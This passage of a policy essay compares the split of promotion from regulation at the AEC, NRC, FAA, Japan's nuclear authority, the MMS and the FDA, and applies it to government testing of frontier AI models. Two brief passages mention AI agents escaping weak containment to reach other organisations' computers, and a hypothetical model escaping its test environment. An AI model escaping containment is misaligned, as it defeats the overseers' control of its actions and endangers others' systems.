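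The AEC also made decisions that promotion can't easily explain. It informally barred reactors from city centres. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, although most radiation experts thought the existing risk was small and the industry protested. The agency hoped to reassure the public, though, which a promoter may want as much as a regulator. No accident at a commercial reactor killed a member of the public while the AEC was in charge. Serious accidents are rare, so this record doesn't show that the AEC's decisions were sound, and historians have to judge the agency more by its reasoning than by the harm it caused.

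### What carries over to AI

The pressure of a foreign race has a close parallel in AI. Senator Albert Gore Sr. said in 1956 that anything other than victory in nuclear power would be "a disastrous defeat". Officials who believe something similar about AI may also accept a promise of later tests because waiting seems dangerous. The risk that Justice Douglas saw in approving a project by stages applies to AI too. A developer that has spent billions on training a model, and whose chosen partners already use it, will be harder to refuse than one that is still planning.

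The AEC's research budget and its unpublished accident study are more useful guides than the Fermi vote. They suggest that a promoting agency can weaken safety without ordering anyone to approve a dangerous product, by funding fewer tests or publishing less of the results. A separate chain of command for testers would therefore not be enough if a promotional office still controlled their money and publications. The AEC's example can't explain why CAISSI stopped releasing its safety reports.

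The largest difference between the AEC and an AI regulator is ownership. The AEC owned the nuclear fuel, the main laboratories and the weapons plants, and it had developed much of the technology it licensed, so it was judging its own work as well as a private industry's. Because the US government does not own the leading AI models, an AI regulator may be less attached to a particular design but more dependent on the firms it oversees.

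The AEC made nuclear weapons throughout its existence, which gave it a military purpose and a habit of secrecy that a civilian AI office need not have. But the present American arrangement is not fully separate from weapons work, because the NSA, a Pentagon agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the armed forces buy AI.

A regulator also has more chances to correct a mistake with a reactor than with an open-weight model. A reactor took years to build and stayed in one place, so the AEC could order changes before it began operating and inspect it afterwards. The AEC's two-step licence would offer little protection for an open-weight model, because once the public had downloaded it, the regulator would have no second decision to make.

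## Did splitting promoters from regulators improve safety?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) regulatory work but none of its promotional duties. However, four of the NRC's first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), a survey of everyone who has served on the commission. The agency's first serious test was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

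### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though the containment building held and little radiation got out. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident and the NRC.

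The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that promotional attitudes persisted after the split. It quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Commission's finding of "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". The Commission thought the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected safety as a whole. If several plants shared a safety problem, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976, the agency's outside advisers asked for more study of unlikely accidents before Unit 2 at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue and licensed the plant two years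 later without resolving it.

In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off emergency cooling water, as operators later did in the Three Mile Island accident. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his office to act on this. A week before the accident, he went directly to two commissioners, who thought the matter deserved more attention.

Some of these failings look like the AEC's, but others could occur at a regulator with no interest in the industry's growth. For example, the NRC's main offices seldom shared information, and none of them studied how operators interact with their controls. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for Unit 2 had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

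The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed the NRC's behaviour more visibly than the split had. The agency issued no new operating licences until February 1980, stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and, by 1987, was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. The split had not produced these measures in the four years before the accident, but it may have made them easier to adopt, because an agency that still had to promote nuclear power might have resisted them.

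### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of certain reactors to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. They had to inspect by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to shut the plant for refueling. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February.

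In March 2002, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking tubes had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let Davis-Besse delay its shutdown largely to spare the company the cost of shutting down earlier. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* adds that staff were reluctant to act against a plant without absolute proof of a problem, despite strong signs that Davis-Besse was breaking the rules.

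Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected most of the findings on behalf of a unanimous commission. He called four of the five "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and the fifth only partly correct (Meserve 2003). He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks inspectors later found were within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

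GAO was also critical, but mostly on technical grounds. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. Its resident inspectors had seen boric acid deposits on the lid but hadn't recognised what they might mean. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. The NRC's ignorance of the plant's condition probably did at least as much harm as its sympathy for the company's finances.

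Still, the inspector general linked the concern about cost to one of the NRC's official performance goals, reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden". The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it had reason to worry about the industry's costs because Congress controlled its budget. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici had threatened to cut that budget by a third unless the agency regulated more flexibly.

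### Did the NRC make reactors too slow and costly?

Many supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in new reactors had little reason to approve them promptly. Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania illustrates the slowdown. Unit 1 received its operating licence six years after its construction permit of June 1970, and Unit 2 received its licence thirteen years after its permit of May 1974. After inflation, American reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per unit of capacity as those finished in the early 1970s.

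Plant operators also said the NRC cared too much about details. In a study several utilities commissioned in 1994, the consultants Towers Perrin found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Although the utilities paid for the study, the NRC's inspector general corroborated part of it a year later, finding that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

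However, licensing had slowed before the NRC existed. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation favours the growth of nuclear power, report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Other accounts give a smaller rise, but either way it happened under the AEC, which was trying to promote reactors. The Calvert Cliffs ruling then added about two years to the cases before the agency.

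Costs rose for several reasons. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, labour became more expensive and financing became harder. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island. Regulation also raised costs, because the NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. A simple comparison of dates or prices cannot show how much of the increase regulation caused.

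The same difficulty applies to Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia that began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. They were the first reactors built under a combined licence for construction and operation, which the NRC had introduced partly to make building easier. The design needed 180 small changes during construction, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process. But Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, also went bankrupt during the project, and American suppliers and builders were out of practice.

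The NRC has not always been reluctant to license reactors. When utilities planned a nuclear revival in the 2000s, the agency increased its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. By 2010 it had received 18 applications for 28 reactors. Utilities never built most of them, mainly because a recession held down demand and shale gas made electricity cheap. Under the same regulator, existing plants went from running at just over 60 percent of capacity in the 1980s to more than 90 percent from about 2000.

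Over-caution would be a safety problem as well as an economic one. Coal causes far more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity because it pollutes the air. If strict licensing led utilities to burn more coal, the split could have made the public less safe even while making reactors safer. How far this happened depends on how much of the delay the NRC caused and what utilities would otherwise have built, and both are disputed.

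### The NRC's new mission

Congress partly accepted the criticism that the NRC was too cautious when it passed the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The new statement, which the NRC adopted in January 2025, says the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

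President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and of ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. The order gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations, set deadlines for licensing decisions and called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first NRC commissioner a president had removed. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff left that year, including many of its most senior technical experts.

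Changes to the rules followed quickly. In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, 21 months ahead of the legal deadline. By August it had issued more than 20 draft rules under the order. One, on radiation protection, would still assume that any dose may be harmful, but would replace the open-ended duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable with a graded approach.

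Reviews have also sped up. The NRC completed its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11 percent under budget. That review began in 2024, before the order, so earlier reforms deserve some of the credit. Longstreth and colleagues welcome the progress but warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency down, and that public support depends on its visible independence.

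The ADVANCE Act does not make the NRC responsible for winning orders for American reactors, so in that sense the agency has not returned to a dual mandate. But Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", and insists that enabling reactors is neither a shortcut nor a compromise. The new rules are too recent to show how the agency would handle the difficult case of a popular reactor design with an unresolved safety problem.

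### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost its duty to promote civil aviation but kept all its offices and staff. Since 1958 the law had required it to do this as well as keep flying safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña defended the airline's safety in the days after the crash, but within weeks the FAA had found serious deficiencies and ValuJet had stopped flying.

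That October Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's main duties. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the agency to reorganise. Under a separate section of the law, the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The change therefore tested little beyond the effect of rewording the agency's mandate.

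American airlines became much safer over the next two decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 none had a crash with a large loss of life. The new wording may have helped, but better cockpit warning systems also helped, as did a programme in which airlines, manufacturers and the FAA pooled their safety data.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the work, an arrangement Congress had encouraged for years. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development.

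After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The FAA had lost its duty to promote aviation more than 22 years earlier. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. This addressed the weakness more directly than another change to the FAA's mandate would have.

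### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators.

In September 2012 Japan opened a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners, and attached it to the environment ministry instead of the industry ministry. The authority wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Court orders and local opposition kept some of the others shut, and owners decided many were not worth upgrading. In November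 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

This is the clearest change in behaviour after any of these splits. It is hard to tell how much of it came from moving the regulator out of the economy ministry, because a disaster on that scale would have made almost any Japanese regulator stricter. Japan also had to import more gas and coal as a result of its caution.

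Political pressure returned once energy prices rose. In February 2023 the authority voted four to one for new rules to accompany the government's plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, saw no safety reason for the change, and a colleague who voted in favour complained that the commissioners had been rushed.

### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. A month after the spill began, the Interior Department decided to break up the MMS, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts. Three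 separate bodies eventually took over leasing, revenue collection and safety regulation.

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied how MMS worked to test the most common explanation for the spill, that the agency had failed to police oil production because it earned money from it. According to *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), MMS had already separated tax collection from offshore oversight. Each had its own associate director, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. Before the spill, reformers had wanted the two groups to work together more closely, because their separation seemed to be costing the government revenue.

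The agency's funding didn't fit the popular explanation either. MMS kept some of the fees it collected to pay for its own work, but these came from leases not yet producing oil, so it would have collected more by stopping companies from producing. If the money had any influence, it should have made MMS stricter.

Carrigan found a stronger case for conflict between safety and leasing. The officials who oversaw drilling worked closely with those who leased the seabed, and politicians and the public had wanted more offshore energy for fifteen years. According to a review from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, at Carrigan's university, he concluded that any neglect of safety resulted directly from this political and public pressure. The agency's structure mattered because it exposed the safety staff to that pressure.

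MMS itself came from an earlier reorganisation. The Interior Department created it in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had collected royalties badly while concentrating on science. Carrigan sees a cycle in this history, in which governments combine jobs to improve coordination, divide them after a scandal to prevent conflict, and may combine them again when coordination suffers.

No American offshore spill of similar size has followed the 2010 break-up. But Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under an administration that wanted more oil production, the bureau also relaxed some of the drilling rules it had introduced after the disaster, even though it had no leasing business of its own to protect.

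### Carrigan's wider comparison

Case studies like these usually begin with a disaster, so they leave out agencies that combined several jobs and had no disaster. For a broader comparison, Carrigan used the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's budget office used to score nearly every federal programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. He took ratings from 2002 to 2008, matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies, and calculated each agency's average score on a scale of 0 to 100.

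He then compared agencies that mainly regulated, such as the NRC, with regulators that also had another substantial job, such as the Bureau of Land Management, and with agencies that had no important regulatory role. The regulators with another job scored 32 percent lower than the other regulators and 17 percent lower than the non-regulators, according to a review of his book published by the Cato Institute. In government staff surveys, employees of regulators with several jobs were less likely to know how their work related to the agency's goals, which may be one reason for the lower scores.

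In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), he found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An official who both inspects a company and offers it help faces this conflict, as would an AI agency that both restricted a developer's model and promoted it abroad.

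These results support splitting agencies in general, but they don't show that promotion causes accidents. The White House was rating its own programmes, and it measured how well they met their goals rather than how safe an industry was. A strict regulator that did needless damage could still score well. Many of the second jobs in Carrigan's data, such as collecting taxes or managing public land, differ from promoting an industry. Agencies with several jobs may also have had more difficult work to begin with.

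Carrigan doesn't recommend splitting every such agency. His doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), argued that a combined agency can sometimes do better than two separate ones, because people pursuing conflicting goals may still need to coordinate their work. Managers can put the conflicting jobs in separate divisions, as MMS did, but the agency then loses some of the benefit of combining them.

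An agency that only regulates can have conflicting priorities too. Carrigan and Poole cite a study of Britain's former Financial Services Authority, which had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. Under political and media pressure, it put so much effort into customer protection that it neglected the banks' own risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Israel's banking supervisor had the same two tasks and faced similar pressure but continued to put the soundness of banks first.

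### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

Governments usually split an agency soon after a major accident. Such accidents are rare, so the next few years will probably be quieter whatever the government does. Suppose an industry has a 4 percent chance of a major accident each year. If a split had no effect on that risk, the industry would still have a 66 percent chance of going ten years without another major accident. If the split halved the risk, the chance would be 82 percent. A decade without one is therefore only weak evidence that a split improved safety.

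The effect of a split on safety is hard to isolate because other changes come at the same time. A disaster usually brings a regulator more money, new leaders and stricter rules, and companies become more careful because they have seen the harm an accident can do. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants. The NRC had already been separate from the promotion of nuclear power for four years, so the improvements that followed can't simply be credited to the split.

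The choice of leaders may matter as much as the division of duties. Carrigan and Poole report that, in the same federal ratings, agencies led by career civil servants scored higher than those led by political appointees, apparently because many appointees had little relevant experience. A split could therefore look successful only because a capable new head arrived at the same time.

Comparisons over longer periods are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what would have happened without the split. The 737 MAX crashes don't prove that the 1996 law was useless, since a more promotional FAA might have allowed other accidents.

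### What a split changes and what it leaves alone

Splitting promotion from regulation does make an agency's priorities easier to see. The Kemeny Commission could hold the NRC to a law intended to separate regulation from promotion, whereas the AEC's critics faced an agency that was following its instructions to do both. Carrigan and Poole also note that elected officials can more easily oversee two agencies with distinct jobs than one that can trade those jobs off internally.

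A split can also change staff careers if the law provides for it. Japan restricted the new authority's staff from returning to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, so that officials would not depend on a ministry they had ruled against for their next job. The rule did not restrict moves from those ministries to the authority, and in 2022 former economy ministry officials held the top three posts in its secretariat. Splitting an agency also does not affect movement between the regulator and industry. Three of the NRC's five commissioners in August 2026 had worked for nuclear companies, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975.

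Splitting promoters from regulators could plausibly increase trust even when safety stays the same. MMS lost its credibility after the Gulf spill because people saw a conflict of interest, whether or not that conflict had caused the accident. Longstreth and colleagues think the NRC's reputation for independence helps American companies sell reactors abroad. But the split didn't guarantee trust, as the NRC found in 1979.

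After promotion is split off, the regulator still depends on companies for much of its information. Before Three Mile Island, utilities reported their own incidents to the NRC, although a report might lead to expensive new requirements. At Tsuruga, the operator had rewritten geological records that the Japanese authority needed for its review. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have the same problem, whether or not it also had a duty to promote the industry.

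Splitting a regulator from a promotional agency also doesn't insulate it from politicians who want the industry to grow. The NRC used to publish early drafts of its rules so that companies and the public could point out problems before it formally proposed them. Under a 2025 executive order, it must now send its rules to the White House for review and can no longer share those drafts.

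## Does the power to block a model distort its testing?

A regulator that relies on companies for information may get less of it once it can block their products. Its officials may also test less carefully if they already lean towards approving or refusing a product. Simple arithmetic shows how both effects could arise, but the best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine and aviation.

### The cutoff for withholding a model

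Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, is dangerous with probability p. Releasing a dangerous model causes the public a loss of H, and withholding a safe one causes a loss of C. The expected loss is therefore pH from releasing Heron and (1 − p)C from withholding it. An official who wants to minimize the public's expected loss should withhold Heron when pH is larger, which happens when p is above C/(C + H). If H is 90 and C is 10, the cutoff is 10/100, or 0.10.

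Now give the official a duty to keep the country ahead in AI, so that withholding a safe model costs them a further leadership loss, L, of 20. The cutoff rises to 30/120, or 0.25. If Heron had a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, this official would release it, although release would cost the public 13.5 on average and withholding it only 8.5. (Some of L may be a real loss to the public, in which case it belongs in C. Only the rest is a bias.)

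Fear of blame pushes the cutoff down. An official who expects a disaster to end their career might count its harm as 190. With no leadership loss, their cutoff is 10/200, or 0.05. They would refuse a model with a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, even though the public would be better off with it. An L of about 11 brings the cutoff back to 0.10, so a duty to promote AI can correct an official's judgement as well as distort it. But a legislature can't measure fear of blame that precisely, and an L of 20 would raise the cutoff too far, to about 0.14. The fear also grows after an accident and fades in quiet years, while the duty stays the same.

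Either bias can also lead to less testing. Suppose the evidence puts Heron's chance of being dangerous at 15 percent, and another week of tests would either raise that to 22 percent or lower it to 8 percent. An official with a cutoff of 10 percent needs those tests, because they will settle the decision. An official with a cutoff of 25 percent would release Heron whatever the result, and one with a cutoff of 5 percent would withhold it, so both would consider the tests a waste of time. They could skip them without falsifying anything. The AEC's neglect of its emergency cooling research fits this pattern, since the man who controlled the funding thought careful construction mattered more than the research results.

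### Goals that are easy to measure

Promotion can crowd out safety even at an honest agency. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason in a general theory of jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. The harder the neglected task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. An employer who can divide the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

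Exports, launch dates and market share are easy to count, whereas success in safety is largely a matter of accidents that don't happen. This reasoning favours moving promotion to another office. It gives less support for separating testing from access decisions, because success is hard to measure in both. A separate laboratory would have a version of the same problem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, but a laboratory could raise that number by making each one shallower.

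Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied the theory to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). Congress can't pay an agency by results, but it can cut the agency's budget or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber argues that an agency will neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with measurable ones, even if no industry has captured the agency and its officials want what Congress wants. The problem is smaller when two goals help each other. Safety and growth in AI may do so over a decade, since a disaster could set the industry back, but they conflict in the week before a launch, because another test would delay it.

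Biber's remedies all have drawbacks. Congress can take back a decision, but it has little time. It can split an agency, but the goals may be too closely connected to divide, a concern Carrigan shares. It can also have a second agency watch the first, with the power either to comment on its decisions or to block them. The power to block is more effective but tends to bring more lawsuits.

### Drug-review deadlines

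One of Biber's examples is the Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and let patients have good ones quickly. Speed is much easier to measure than safety. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required it to meet these targets. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

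In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of their maker dropping a dosage form. The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

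The drugs approved just before a deadline might have been riskier to begin with, since difficult drugs take longer to review. However, the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and many of the hardest cases were probably among them. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because reviewers have some choice about which files to finish on time.

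FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that a corrected analysis showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their main conclusion, and in 2012 he and other co-authors again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The original study is a good reason to worry about deadlines, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm they do, because so few drugs are withdrawn that reclassifying a handful can change the result.

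The 30-day window in the June executive order is a tenth as long as the FDA's standard target. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, so a reviewer with doubts can miss the deadline and keep working. Under the order, however, the developer may give the model to its trusted partners after 30 days, whether or not the testers have finished. Testers who only report cannot rush an approval, because they don't grant one, but they may drop slow tests, such as a long attack on a simulated network, in favour of quick ones.

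If a gatekeeper had to rule by the thirtieth day, the riskiest approvals might come in the last week. Requiring testers to list their unfinished tests would at least show what the gatekeeper didn't know. Letting officials extend the review for a stated reason would help more, though developers would want a limit on the number of extensions. Money also matters. The FDA's deadlines came with fees to pay for more reviewers, whereas CAISI's budget stayed the same.

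### What a developer chooses to share

Before sharing anything with a tester, a developer weighs the value of the testing against the risk of a block. The testing might uncover weak points or bring advice from people who know what hostile states are attempting. If the testing is worth V to the developer, and sharing brings a chance q of a block, which would mean a loss of B, the developer gains by sharing when V is greater than qB. If V is 5 and B is 100, for example, it gains only when the chance of a block is below 5 percent. It would share at 2 percent, where the expected loss is 2, but not at 10 percent, where the expected loss is 10.

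Alarming information is the most likely to lead to a block, so a developer will be most tempted to hide the information that testers most need. Testers can treat a developer's silence about an experiment as a bad sign only if they know that the developer ran it.

A developer deciding whether to share should count only the extra risk that sharing creates. According to the dates in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos three days after their release. The tip had come from another company, so keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic. If a developer faces a 6 percent chance of a block when it keeps quiet and 10 percent when it shares, sharing adds only 4 to its expected loss, which is less than V. Other developers could therefore have concluded from the June restriction either that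 cooperating was dangerous or that keeping quiet would not protect them.

Compulsory access adds a penalty for hiding things. In the 10 percent case, the developer is 5 better off if it keeps quiet. A fine of 100 with a 10 percent chance of discovery would cost it 10 on average, enough to make it share. A law can require access to the model itself, its weights, its logs and the results of past tests, but it can't so easily obtain an engineer's hunch about where the safeguards are weak. It also can't obtain the results of an experiment that the developer decided not to run, although an inspector who thinks of the experiment can order it.

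### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once handed a safety programme to NASA because pilots feared the FAA's powers. After an airliner crashed in December 1974, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended a system for reporting dangerous incidents, and the FAA set one up the following spring, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA promised to waive most punishments for people who reported promptly. Reynard, who directed the NASA programme, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others still had misgivings about confessing to an agency that could discipline them. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* gives the same reason for the handover. The FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to take over, and NASA began collecting reports on 15 April 1976.

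Under the rules Reynard describes, a pilot sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. An expert may call the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip and removes all other identifying details from the report. The FAA may not ask who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, the pilot can use the strip to avoid a penalty, provided the violation was accidental, the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years, and the report was sent within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

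The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. Reynard found that in more than 70 percent of them, people described human errors, often their own. Reports kept coming after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. Reynard thinks such a system might survive without any waiver of punishment, but not without a promise that the regulator won't use a report against the person who filed it. According to the pilots' association AOPA, legislation also helped by naming NASA as the recipient of the reports instead of leaving the choice open.

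This is good evidence that people tell a regulator less when it can punish them, but weaker evidence that moving the programme to NASA solved the problem by itself, because NASA also made the reports anonymous and shared what it learned from them with pilots. The FAA's version lasted less than a year, too short for a fair comparison. Reynard was also describing a programme he ran.

In an AI version, removing the name from a report would also do little to hide its source, because only half a dozen companies could have written it. The FAA can often act on a pilot's report without harming the pilot, for instance by moving a confusing runway sign. But if a developer reports that Heron escaped from its test environment, the obvious response is to delay Heron, which is what the developer feared. NASA's approach would therefore suit near misses that a developer has already dealt with, where the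 gatekeeper could safely promise not to impose a fine.

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force instead told developers that they must report security incidents. Reynard accepts that compulsory reporting produces more data, but he expects the reports to be more superficial because people don't know how the authorities will use them.

### What AI developers have shown testers

Until June 2026, developers seemed to be sharing more with the American testers. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had tested some models that were still unreleased, and NIST said developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced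 or removed, which let testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its defences. A company that expected its model to be blocked would have good reason to withhold such a version.

CAISI had no power to block a release, so the disclosure model would predict this openness. But NIST wrote the account itself and doesn't mention anything developers refused to hand over.

Private evaluators can't block a release either, and they have had much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) notes that many of them could only send questions to a model and study its answers, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. It gives CAISI's and the British institute's tests as examples of deeper access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have also never seen developers' live internal systems, even though weak monitoring and containment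 in those systems have allowed AI agents to escape and reach other organisations' computers.

Developers may refuse access even to a tester without a veto. They also want to protect trade secrets, and a small private firm may have less to offer them than a government laboratory with classified knowledge. If a developer rates the expected harm from a leak at 6 and the benefit of testing at 5 on the same scale, it will refuse even when there is no chance of a block.

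Developers' written commitments are also modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, recognisably Anthropic's, that commits the company to publish summaries of its evaluations and to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protections than its basic standard. The paper notes that the policy did not require outsiders to replicate the results. The government would therefore learn of a danger but would have to rely on the company's own assessment of how large it was.

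The most useful evidence would be a comparison of what developers gave CAISI before and after the June controls, and nobody has published one.

### More than one tester

The US government has also influenced which models a foreign tester sees. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute missed out on a new model for the second time in a month when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

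An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, which is a legitimate aim. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The companies may have complied because they feared another block, or to keep on good terms with their own government. In either case, the British institute's own powers didn't cause it to lose access, since it can't block a model.

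A second tester is valuable partly because two bodies are harder to influence than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed in a formal model that splitting the monitoring of a company among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. A company that wants a favour then has to collude with each regulator, and none of them controls all the information. If an American laboratory played down a weakness in Heron, a British report might reveal it.

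The classified benchmark in the June order has no such check. Iris Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency helps both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She would bring in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and leave the final decision to officials. The centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI. Liu also concedes that an extra assessor would take more time.

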